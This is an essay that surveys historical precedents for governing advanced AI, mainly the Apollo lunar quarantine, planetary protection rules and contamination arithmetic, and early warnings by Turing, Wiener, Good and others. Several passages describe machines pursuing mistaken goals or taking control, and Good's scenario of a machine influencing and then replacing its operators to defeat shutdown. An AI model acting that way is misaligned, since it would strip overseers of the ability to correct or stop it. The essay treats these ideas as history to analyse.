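# Historical precedents from computing and spaceflight for governing the risks of advanced AI

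## The cases and the ideas needed to compare them

On 24 July 1969 the three astronauts of Apollo 11, the first mission to land people on the Moon, came down in the Pacific Ocean and went into quarantine. NASA kept Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins in a sealed trailer and then in a laboratory in Houston, where it also held their spacecraft and 49 pounds of lunar samples. NASA's *50 Years Ago* attributes the quarantine to "an overabundance of caution", because the crew might have brought back dangerous lunar microorganisms. The isolation was to last 21 days from their first contact with lunar material. A doctor checked the men daily, and they left on the evening of 10 August with nobody ill. TIME's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?*, published the same year, reported that most scientists saw little chance of any life on the Moon.

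NASA had spent years and millions of dollars on a hazard that nobody had ever seen. Since the 1950s, scientists and governments have had to decide what to do about several such hazards in computing and spaceflight, and the people who govern advanced AI now face the same kind of decision. What they can learn from the earlier cases depends on which ones make good precedents. A precedent is an earlier case that people use to guide a present decision because the two share features that matter.

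### The bodies and the cases

NASA has run the US civil space programme since 1958. The National Academy of Sciences, a private society of scientists that advises the US government, set up a Space Science Board in spring 1958 to assess the scientific side of space exploration. The International Council of Scientific Unions founded the international counterpart, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), in October 1958. COSPAR maintains the international guidelines on biological contamination in space, which are not legally binding.

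The first case involves warnings but no accidents. Between 1950 and 1976, mathematicians and computer scientists argued that an intelligent machine might pursue a goal its makers had not meant to give it. From 1957, scientists and space agencies worked out rules against carrying life between worlds. NASA applied some of those rules in the Apollo quarantine, which it dropped in 1971. From the first crewed flights in 1961 to the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA also had to judge how likely it was to lose a crew. Engineers meanwhile wrote software with more possible states than anyone could test. From 1971, programmers wrote software that spread from one computer to another by itself. The US government came to require launch approval, which is permission to fly a hazardous mission, for spacecraft with nuclear power sources. Plans to bring samples back from Mars raise similar questions.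 The last case is current. In 2026, AI companies disclosed failures to contain their own models and paused some of their work, while lawmakers proposed new controls.

### Lederberg, planetary protection and DENDRAL

Joshua Lederberg, an American geneticist who won a Nobel Prize in 1958, played a part in both the spaceflight and computing cases. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, the launch excited Lederberg but also made him fear two kinds of accident. Spacecraft might carry organisms from Earth to another world, which is now called forward contamination, or bring organisms from another world to Earth, which is called back contamination. The rules and practices for preventing both are known as planetary protection. Lederberg's letters persuaded the president of the National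 Academy of Sciences to put the matter before its council, which released a statement of concern in February 1958.

Forward contamination was mainly a threat to science. Lederberg and Cowie pointed out in *Moondust* (1958) that a rocket could already crash on the Moon, but nobody could yet bring a sample back. So people could spoil the evidence years before they could use it. For example, microbes from Earth might ruin a later test of whether life can travel between worlds. Back contamination threatened public health and farming.

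Lederberg was worried, but he also had something to gain. The National Library of Medicine notes that his campaign won biologists a place in the space programme and a share of its research money. His warning could still be right, but anyone weighing an early warning should ask what both the person giving it and the engineers who dismiss it stand to gain.

The NASA connection also drew Lederberg into computing. In 1960 the agency asked him to set up an instrument laboratory at Stanford, which designed ways of testing for life on Mars. He recalled in *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* that "the stake was worth odds I knew were very long". The laboratory settled on the mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass. Ethanol and methyl ether contain the same atoms, so a chemist cannot tell them apart by total mass and has to reason backwards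 from the fragments.

In 1965 Lederberg, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the chemist Carl Djerassi began to build DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from an instrument's data. It worked through the possible arrangements of atoms, discarded those that broke known structural constraints, and selected the one that best matched the data. The National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* calls it the first use of AI in biomedical research. It was also a prototype of the expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a narrow problem. After more than a decade of work it could still analyse only certain groups of compounds. A Mars instrument connected Lederberg's work in spaceflight and computing, and he did not carry a theory of risk from one field to the other. His own list of what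 led to DENDRAL includes Mars instruments, logic, genetics and his meetings with AI researchers.

### Containment and independent review

The argument about lunar microbes produced early versions of two safeguards that appear again in later cases. One is containment, which means using physical or technical barriers to keep a possible hazard inside a controlled space. People can use containment before they know what the hazard is, or whether there is one, but it slows access to whatever is inside. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) describes how biologists wanted strict quarantine for the lunar samples, while geologists wanted pristine rock quickly. The Houston laboratory had to use the same set of walls to keep Earth's microbes out and any lunar microbes in.

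Independent review means a safety judgement by people who do not answer to those running the project. The National Academy of Sciences' *Policy Resolution Concerning Quarantine of Materials of Planetary Origin* (1960), written for the Space Science Board to send to NASA, makes the case for it. The resolution accepted that NASA should run space missions but said that it "cannot be expected to take responsibility" for policy that mainly concerned public health. Other agencies had long experience of quarantine but had shown no interest in planets, so the resolution proposed a joint committee of NASA, the Public Health Service, the Department of Agriculture and others. Because NASA would have had a seat on the body reviewing its own missions, the review would have been only partly independent, and much would have depended on whether the outside members could actually stop a flight.

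### Why a very unlikely event can deserve attention

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A fire with a 1-in-10 chance of killing 5 people has an expected harm of 0.5 deaths. A dam failure with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 50,000 people has an expected harm of 5 deaths, so by this measure it deserves ten times as much attention as the fire, even though the dam will almost certainly hold.

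The same calculation can be done for the Moon. In March 1966 George Mueller, head of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, told a congressional subcommittee that the chance of bringing back deadly material was "one in a hundred million". Within months he told another that it was "one in a billion". He attributed both figures to biologists. Carter remarks that the odds had "somehow" grown by a factor of ten, though nobody had brought back a lunar sample in between. Congress approved 8.1 million dollars to build the laboratory. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the organism would have killed all of the roughly 3.5 billion people then alive and that the laboratory would have removed the whole risk. The table also includes a more pessimistic guess for comparison.

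| Guessed probability | Expected deaths | Building cost per expected death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3,500 | about $2,300 |
| 1 in 100 million | 35 | about $230,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.5 | about $2.3 million |

The laboratory is worth far more than it costs in some rows and is a debatable expense in others. The multiplication is correct, but the first column is a guess, and the arithmetic can't make it more accurate.

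Errors also multiply when an estimate depends on a chain of guesses. The drafters at the National Academy of Sciences broke the risk into three questions: do microbes live on other planets, could they grow on Earth, and could they harm people? The last question divided scientists most sharply. Some argued that a germ normally needs elaborate adaptations to infect humans, which it could evolve only alongside human-like hosts. Others argued that human defences evolved against Earth's microbes and might fail to recognise an organism with a different chemistry. Such an organism might also do serious economic damage without infecting anyone. If a committee puts the chance of "yes" at 1 in 100 for each question, given "yes" to the earlier ones, the chance of the whole chain is 1 in a million. If the right figure at each step is 1 in 10, the chance is actually 1 in 1,000, so a tenfold error at each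 step has made the final estimate a thousand times too low.

The reasoning behind an estimate may also be wrong. Suppose the committee estimates the risk at 1 in a billion and is 99% sure that its argument is sound. Suppose also that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is unsound. The overall risk is then about 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the committee's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

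People make two opposite errors when weighing a small chance of great harm. One is to treat the small probability as zero. The historian Dagomar Degroot found signs of this in NASA's archives, where officials knew of a remote threat to all life but focused on smaller, likelier problems. Deccan Herald reports that he sees the same habit in climate change, nuclear weapons and AI. The other error is to consider only the size of the harm. If the imagined harm is large enough, multiplying it by almost any invented probability gives an alarming result, and no project could ever go ahead. Expected harm is most useful for showing how much a decision depends on a guess.

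### Hazards that may not exist

Everyone agrees that rockets can explode, so the open question is how often they will. If 4 launches in 100 fail, engineers have a rough failure rate. They can recover the wreckage, find the part that broke, change it and see whether the rate falls.

With lunar microbes, there was possibly nothing to count. The Space Science Board's conference on back contamination in July 1964 concluded that "negative data will not prove that extraterrestrial life does not exist". Apollo Explorer's copy of NASA's official history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, records that an anonymous reader in Houston pencilled "Like witches" beside that sentence. Negative data add up slowly. If 100 independent samples are all sterile, a scientist can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 100 such samples carry life, and can say nothing about unsampled places.

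The inability to disprove a hazard does not by itself justify a quarantine, since nobody can prove that witches do not exist either. There has to be some positive reason to think the hazard plausible, and the Moon and Mars differed in this respect. Lederberg (1969), in *Surprises From The Moon*, called the case for zero risk from the Moon "quite persuasive", because the Moon has no atmosphere and so no surface moisture, and meteorite impacts had already thrown lunar material onto Earth many times. For Mars, those who drafted the 1960 resolution thought the evidence of life encouraging enough to warrant a substantial search.

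People also take precautions less readily against a hazard they doubt exists than against one they have seen, such as a rocket explosion. Lederberg argued that the whole programme of bringing astronauts home rested on the conclusion that there was no risk, because an effective quarantine against a real global infection would have meant being ready to sacrifice the crew or send them back, and both were unthinkable. He concluded more generally that under the pressures of a space mission "no system of precautions will be properly enforced" against purely hypothetical threats.

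### How an argument from precedent works

Someone who argues from precedent points to an earlier case in which a measure had a certain result. They claim that the present case shares the features that produced the result, and conclude that the same measure would work similarly now. The argument depends mostly on the claim about shared features, because two cases can be alike in many ways and still differ in the feature that produced the result.

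In a memo to Lederberg, *Back-contamination and the goals of exobiological research*, the biologist Norman Horowitz (1960) compared the position of space scientists with that of Europe in the decade before Columbus sailed. If Europeans had known that Columbus would bring back syphilis, they might have kept him in Spain. Horowitz thought they would surely have let him go if they had also known the benefits of the New World. He concluded that a ban on returning spacecraft would be unwise, since the risk was small and the gains from open traffic with the planets might be very large.

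Horowitz's analogy between syphilis and back contamination fails because their worst outcomes differ. Syphilis plagued Europe for centuries but left it populated, whereas back contamination could, at worst, have ended human life, leaving nobody to enjoy the benefits. Horowitz also counted only the harms and benefits to Europe. European diseases killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, so from their perspective the same voyage is a precedent for strict quarantine. The claim that the voyage brought syphilis to Europe is also uncertain, because historians still dispute where the disease came from.

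Horowitz also knew how the story ended, and so does nearly everyone who argues from precedent. People pick their cases after the outcome is known. Imagine that experts warn about 100 projects, that every project ignores the warning, and that 5 end in disaster. A historian who studies only those 5 will find an ignored warning each time and may decide that ignoring warnings leads to disaster. In the other 95 projects it led to nothing. (A 5% disaster rate may still be far too high, but that is a different argument.)

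Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge a single case. No lunar germs turned up, and Christopher Kraft, NASA's best-known flight controller, later called the quarantine "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory", as Carter reports. Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same absence of germs, writing that the quarantine looked like a success "only because it was not needed" (quoted in History News Network's *Science Historian*). Judgements made before the outcome was known partly avoid this problem. Lederberg's column appeared on 23 July 1969, the day before splashdown, so the crew's good health could not have influenced his complaint about hypothetical threats. He was already using Apollo as a precedent, arguing that the arrangements would be "quite inappropriate" for samples from Mars and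 that scientists should first learn much more from instruments left on the planet.

The other standing weakness is that disasters leave far better records than successes. The loss of a crew leads to commissions, sworn testimony and extensive documentation, while no inquiry follows when a precaution works. NASA has isolated crews before launch since Apollo 14 in 1971 to keep them from falling ill in flight, and Nautilus' *Why Astronauts Quarantine Before—But Not After—Space Missions* (2026) describes the crew of Artemis II, a mission around the Moon, doing the same in January 2026. Each healthy flight is weak evidence that the practice works, since the crew might have stayed well anyway. Anyone who collects precedents from accident reports will therefore find many safeguards that failed and few that held, and will tend to underrate safeguards in general.

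## The first warnings about intelligent machines, 1950 to 1976

The earliest warnings about intelligent machines came before anyone had built one. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who had set out the basic theory of the computer, argued that a machine might one day think. A year later he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He expected that once machines could learn, they would quickly pass human ability, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He pointed to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, in which a society destroys its machines for fear of this.

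Turing did not recommend destroying anything, and he proposed no safeguard. In another BBC talk that year he mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments, but only to say that people would feel humbled even if it worked. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes his view that the danger was "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. He went from machines that think better than people to machines that rule them without explaining why a machine would seek control or how it would get it.

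### Wiener's argument from checkers

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a danger that could arise even if a machine did not want power. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what has been put into it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and correct it.

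His main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Checkers has too many possible lines of play to work through them all, so the program looked some moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. The score combined features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. A program with fixed weights plays rigidly, so a trick that beats it once will beat it again, but a learning program changes its weights to fit the record of games won and lost.

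In a simplified example of how learning changes the program's play, one move wins a piece but loses 4 points of mobility, while another wins no piece but gains 2 points of mobility. If the program values a piece at 10, capturing scores 6 and the other move scores 2, so it captures. If experience lowers the value of a piece to 4, capturing scores 0 and the program plays the other move. Nobody chose the new weight, although the programmer supplied both features.

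Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who wrote the program. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights nobody knew. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours, and noted that such programs were still clumsy in the endgame because they kept using the same strategy when few pieces were left. He concluded that the makers of these machines had already lost fully effective control of them.

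Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but the machine might finish its task long before they did. An off switch does not solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles, though sound, send back no information about his body's position. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

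Besides being slow, the factory's owner set the wrong goal, asking for bottles when he wanted profit. Wiener saw the same problem in nuclear war. A machine would have to learn from war games, because collecting enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. Somebody would have to write the rules for winning those games, and if the rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Similarly, in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener advised that, before starting a machine that nobody could stop in time, people should check that "the purpose put into the machine" was what they actually wanted.

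These points are much stronger together, because a mistaken goal does little damage if people notice in time, and a machine too fast to correct may be harmless if its goal is right. Wiener's argument also didn't depend on the machine being cleverer than people. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

Samuel's checkers program supports only half of the argument, though. It found moves and weights that Samuel had not foreseen, but it used them to win at checkers, as he wanted. Wiener's examples of machines with mistaken purposes were a hypothetical factory, a hypothetical war machine and some fables.

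### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September with an article he called a refutation. He knew the program better than anyone, but his employer sold computers and had a reason to calm the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline announcing that IBM experts saw no threat from electronic brains. It also quotes Samuel's central point: "A machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic." He wrote that a machine had no will and produced nothing that had not been put into it.

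The claim that a machine produces nothing new is true in one sense, since every weight in Samuel's checkers program followed from his code and the games the program played. But Samuel could not have written those weights down beforehand, or he wouldn't have needed a learning program. Wiener worried that makers could not foresee what their machines would do, and tracing every result back to the maker's instructions doesn't address that worry.

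Samuel also meant his denial that machines have a will to apply to all machines. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer had supplied. This seriously weakens Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Wiener had written that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. Samuel answered that a slave has human needs and wishes, which a machine lacks. His objection does not affect Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by following his instructions.

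Samuel partly agreed with Wiener about the purposes people give machines. He wrote that people should give a machine the right instruction, just as someone who wants a warm house should set the thermostat to 70 degrees and not to 32. They can then go to sleep without fearing that the furnace will change the temperature. This was a fair description of most automatic machinery in 1960. But a thermostat has a single setting, its owner knows what 70 degrees feels like, and a mistake means a cold morning. A country's interests can't be reduced to a single setting, which was the difficulty in Wiener's war game. Samuel showed that machines follow their instructions, but this did not address Wiener's fear that they would follow bad ones.

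Samuel accepted that a machine might design a better machine, but only after someone had told it how to proceed. This is true in principle but offers little protection, because someone may well give it those instructions.

Samuel also recognised that neural networks might be an exception to his case. These machines, made of many simple connected units and trained by example, might behave unpredictably because nobody would know their internal connections. Samuel set the danger aside because the largest networks of the day were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. If practical ones appeared, he wrote, people would have to examine the implications much more closely than he or Wiener had. This part of his reassurance therefore applied only to the machines of 1960, and not to today's leading AI systems, which are neural networks.

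Samuel did not become more worried with time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his comments on an older Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". By then computers had done much good and no machine had seized control, but nobody had built the fast, capable learning machines that Wiener had in mind, so their safety remained untested. In a draft of the same comments, Samuel complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener could have accepted much of that, since the owner is at fault in his bottle factory example.

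### Good's intelligence explosion

In Wiener's account, machines improved only as fast as engineers could improve them. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes, thought that machines would take over improving machines. An early version of the idea appears in a 1959 paper that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such arguments. Good expected either a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

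In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers might create a machine that could design other machines. They would first build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they could match a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen by 1978. He wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines.

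The best-known early warning is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

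The first steps of Good's argument follow from the definition, but calling the result an "explosion" requires a further assumption about speed. Suppose each machine is 1.5 times as capable as the one before, and the first redesign takes two years. If each redesign takes two-thirds as long as the last, because the designers are getting faster, any number of redesigns would fit within six years, until some physical limit intervenes. If every redesign takes two years, the machines are about 440 times as capable after thirty years. If each takes twice as long as the last, because improvements get harder to find, they are only about 5 times as capable by then. Good's argument does not establish which of these is right. In 1962 he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that it did not. An editor of that book added a note that some scientific problems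 might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often leave out this condition. The condition is nearly circular, because people would rely on the machine for instructions on how to control it, but could trust those instructions only if the machine was already on their side.

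Even so, Good wanted the machine built soon. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, which Barrat connects to Good's fears about nuclear arms and other problems that seemed beyond human ability. By 1970 Good was writing more about safeguards. Muehlhauser quotes his answer to the idea of cutting the power, which was that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Cutting the power, Turing's one passing suggestion, would fail if the machine could influence whoever held the switch. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. Late in life, according to Barrat, he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his earlier paper should have been "extinction".

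### Weizenbaum and what computers ought not to do

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, yet people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs might one day treat patients. Weizenbaum objected, for reasons that did not depend on an intelligence explosion or a machine out of control.

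This alarmed Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can. He separated deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life. He would have objected to a computer acting as a judge or therapist even if it gave the same verdicts or replies as a human, because he thought people in those situations were owed understanding from another person. He also opposed uses with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom.

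Samuel's reply to Wiener does not address Weizenbaum's concern, because a machine that perfectly obeyed correct instructions could still be doing a job that Weizenbaum thought it should not have. His position is also closer to a rule than Wiener's, since a hospital or a court could decline to use a computer for certain work. But there is no agreed way to tell which tasks demand wisdom. The AI researcher John McCarthy, reviewing the book that year, objected that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. Weizenbaum appealed mostly to the consciences of scientists and teachers, and did not design a regulator.

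### Why no institution followed

None of these warnings led to a safety body, a binding rule or a budget, whereas the National Academy of Sciences had responded within months to Lederberg's warning about contamination in space. Lack of publicity cannot be the reason. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2017) quotes Wiener on his decision to move from secrecy to "the greatest publicity", and his 1959 lecture made headlines. *Fortune* published Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) with a photograph of Samuel at a checkers board.

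There is good evidence that the public debate was mostly about jobs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as much discussed among mid-century policymakers, who feared it would destroy jobs. Wiener shared that fear. In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he told the head of the car workers' union that he had repeatedly tried to warn the labour movement about automatic machinery. In 1964 Congress created a national commission on automation and economic progress, which reported two years later. The US government was therefore able to organise a response to computers, though that response focused on unemployment.

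The other explanations are inferences from comparing this case with the Moon, and they are less secure than they look. One is that AI had no scheduled event to prepare for. Once the United States had committed to landing people on the Moon by 1970, anyone worried about lunar microbes had a deadline. Turing allowed a range of a thousand years, and Good offered 1978 only "for what it is worth". This difference helps explain why Congress paid for a lunar laboratory and nothing similar for AI. It explains less about the first response in the Moon case, because the Academy issued its statement in February 1958, before anyone had scheduled a landing.

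Another possible reason is that no agency was in charge. NASA ran the Moon missions, and the Public Health Service already had experience with quarantine. AI research was spread across universities, companies and the Defense Department, which paid for much of it but did not regulate its safety. Again, this fits the later spending better than the first alarm, since NASA did not exist in February 1958. Lederberg had worked through the Academy, while Wiener, who had resigned from it in 1941, took his case to the public and the unions. That difference may have mattered as much as the lack of an agency, but this too is a guess.

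There was also no agreed test for the risk from intelligent machines. Biologists could put lunar dust in a culture dish or expose an animal to it, although a negative result proved little. Nobody in 1960 could have told an inspector how to check whether a machine's purpose was the one its owner intended. In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Burden and colleagues (2023) call most thinking on this problem before 2000 "extremely speculative". The lack of a test may help explain the lack of funding, but funding might also have produced a test.

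Expert disagreement probably made inaction easier. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known learning program, said publicly that there was no threat. But disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because most scientists also doubted that there was life on the Moon, and NASA built the quarantine anyway. Slow progress in AI also gave officials a reason to wait. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that his checkers program never met the expectations set for it, and in 1973 a critical review of AI led the British government to cut funding for the field.

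Those who gave the warnings also asked for very little. Turing requested nothing, Wiener called for imagination, and Weizenbaum wanted restraint. Only Good proposed an organisation, a modest association, and he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. The main US society of AI researchers did not convene a study of such long-term questions until 2008.

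## Rules against contaminating other worlds, 1957 to 1984

Joshua Lederberg asked for much more than Turing or Wiener had, and he got most of it. Less than ten years after Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty obliging them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds.

### How the worry became a rule

Lederberg traced his interest in space to a dinner in Calcutta in 1957 with the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane wondered whether the Soviet Union would mark the fortieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution with a thermonuclear explosion on the Moon that would look like a red star from Earth. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history of NASA's planetary protection work, reports that Lederberg took the idea as a sign that military and propaganda rivalry might push science aside completely.

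After Lederberg's campaign at the National Academy of Sciences, its president referred the issue to the International Council of Scientific Unions so that it would not look like an American proposal. In February 1958 the council set up the Committee on Contamination by Extraterrestrial Exploration (CETEX), which met in The Hague that May. CETEX thought Earth's microbes had little chance of growing on the dry, airless Moon. Mars seemed to have water, nitrogen, carbon compounds and sunlight, so the committee recommended against letting any unsterilised craft land there, even by accident. It did not write a code of conduct, because it lacked the data.

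In March 1959 CETEX handed over its work to COSPAR, the council's new permanent committee. The Soviet Union threatened to leave, complaining that Western countries dominated COSPAR, but stayed after winning a permanent vice-presidency alongside an American one. Soviet membership mattered because only the Soviet Union and the United States could then reach another planet, and contamination by either would spoil it for both.

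Lederberg thought CETEX had not gone far enough. In *Report by Professor Joshua Lederberg on the Problem of Extraterrestrial Contamination*, he told the Space Science Board that he had convened a group of biologists from West Coast universities at the request of the physicist Bruno Rossi, who was acting for the board. The group, known as WESTEX, first met at Stanford in February 1959. Its members included Norman Horowitz, who later argued against the rules, and the young astronomer Carl Sagan. They concluded that rigorous decontamination of spacecraft was essential and feasible.

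In August 1959 John Townsend, an assistant director at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, warned that sterilising payloads would be difficult because the centre had no suitable clean rooms and too few biologists, and its staff opened up payloads for testing until the last minute. That October Abe Silverstein, NASA's director of space flight programs, nevertheless ordered that payloads which might hit a celestial body "must be sterilized before launching". The US Army's biological laboratories then found living microbes sealed inside new capacitors and resistors. Sterilising gas could not reach these microbes, and although heat and radiation could, both might ruin the part.

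The first big trial of sterilisation was Ranger, a series of Moon probes whose components NASA heated to 125°C for 24 hours. The project manager ranked reliability first among 16 competing requirements and sterilisation fourteenth. Rangers 3, 4 and 5 were heated, and all three failed in 1962. Many people blamed the heat, although Meltzer notes that Rangers 1 and 2, which had not been heated, had also failed. By November 1962 NASA had told the project to stop heating components. It kept stricter rules for missions to the planets, but there too it gave up trying to kill every microbe, so officials had to decide how small a chance of contamination was acceptable.

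### What the treaty requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the general aim a legal duty. Article IX requires states to conduct their exploration of other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" (quoted in New Space Economy's *A History of Planetary Protection*, 2025). States must also avoid back contamination, meaning adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. They must adopt appropriate measures where necessary, and consult other states before any activity that they have reason to believe could seriously interfere with others' exploration.

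The treaty leaves almost everything else to each government. It doesn't define harmful contamination, set a numerical limit or mention COSPAR. Article XII lets states ask to visit each other's vehicles on another world, but the treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a spacecraft before launch, when it could still be cleaned, or the power to punish a violation. A government that knowingly sent a contaminated lander to Mars would probably be in breach, but one that considered its lander clean enough could easily defend itself. COSPAR's limits applied only where governments chose to adopt them, as NASA did in its own directives in September 1967.

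### The chance of contamination as a product

The limits came from a formula. National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* breaks the chance of contaminating a planet, Pc, into six factors:

Pc ≈ N0 × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

- N0 is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
- R is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive.
- PS is the chance that an organism survives the flight and the descent.
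- PI is the chance that the spacecraft hits the planet, which is close to 1 for a lander and should be tiny for a flyby.
- PR is the chance that the organism gets out of the spacecraft.
- Pg is the chance that it then grows.

Because N0 is a number of organisms, the product is strictly the expected number that will grow. This is almost the same as the probability that at least one will grow when the expected number is small, but not when it is large. For example, an expected number of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 86% if the organisms' fates are independent.

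Engineers could test several of these factors. NASA put known numbers of microbes into rocket engines, fired the engines into a chamber and counted the survivors. It also shot tiny particles at 30,000 feet per second into contaminated spacecraft materials, to see how many living organisms a micrometeoroid would knock loose. Nobody could test growth this way, because nobody had been to Mars.

Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman used this kind of reasoning to work out how clean each spacecraft had to be. They wanted biologists to finish searching Mars for life before contamination became likely, and estimated that the search would take 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments. They set a target of a 99.9% chance that Mars would still be uncontaminated at the end. Leaving the flybys aside, if each lander has a chance x of contaminating Mars, the chance that none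 of the 60 does so is (1 − x)⁶⁰, which equals 0.999 when x is about 1 in 60,000.

A COSPAR study group took up the framework in Florence in May 1964. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) recalled in *Contamination of Mars* that each member present gave his best estimate of every factor, and that the group discussed the results until it agreed on a figure. The Soviet member was ill and missed the discussion. COSPAR then adopted two limits. The chance that a lander carried even one living organism had to be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would accidentally hit the planet could be no more than 3 in 100,000.

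The limit for landers was stricter than Sagan and Coleman's reasoning required. They had counted organisms that escaped onto the surface, but COSPAR counted organisms aboard, including any sealed inside a component that might never break open. The group chose the stricter count because it knew so little about what would leak out of a dead spacecraft over several decades.

### Dividing up an allowance of 1 in 1,000

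In 1969 COSPAR agreed to keep the chance of contaminating a planet below 1 in 1,000 for the whole period of biological exploration, which it took to be 20 years and about 100 missions. A subcommittee had proposed this limit three years earlier. COSPAR gave the United States and the Soviet Union 4.4 in 10,000 each and left 1.2 in 10,000 for everyone else. NASA divided its share among its missions. It initially gave each of the two Viking flights to Mars 7.2 in 100,000, so the American share would have covered about six such flights. It later raised the allowance to 2 in 10,000 for the pair because earlier Mars missions had gone well.

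A simplified example shows how much depends on the guess about growth. Suppose 60 landers split the allowance of 1 in 1,000 equally, so each gets 1 in 60,000. Each lander carries 300,000 organisms, of which 1 in 10 survives the journey and 1 in 100 of the survivors escapes. Without sterilisation, 300 living organisms from each lander would reach the Martian soil. Suppose also that killing nine-tenths of the microbes takes 5 hours at 125°C, which is at the slow end of what NASA measured for spores sealed in plastic.

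All four guesses in the table come from people working on the problem. In the early 1960s, Leonard Jaffe of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put the chance of growth at about 1. NASA used 1 in a million for Viking, although a Space Science Board study in 1970 had estimated 3 in a billion. Another study, in 1978, gave less than 1 in 10 billion for the Martian surface away from the poles.

| Guessed chance that a released microbe grows | Expected number that grow, without heating | Heating needed at 125°C |
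|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 300 | about 36 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,300 | about 6 hours |
| 3 in 1 billion | 1 in 1.1 million | none |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 33 million | none |

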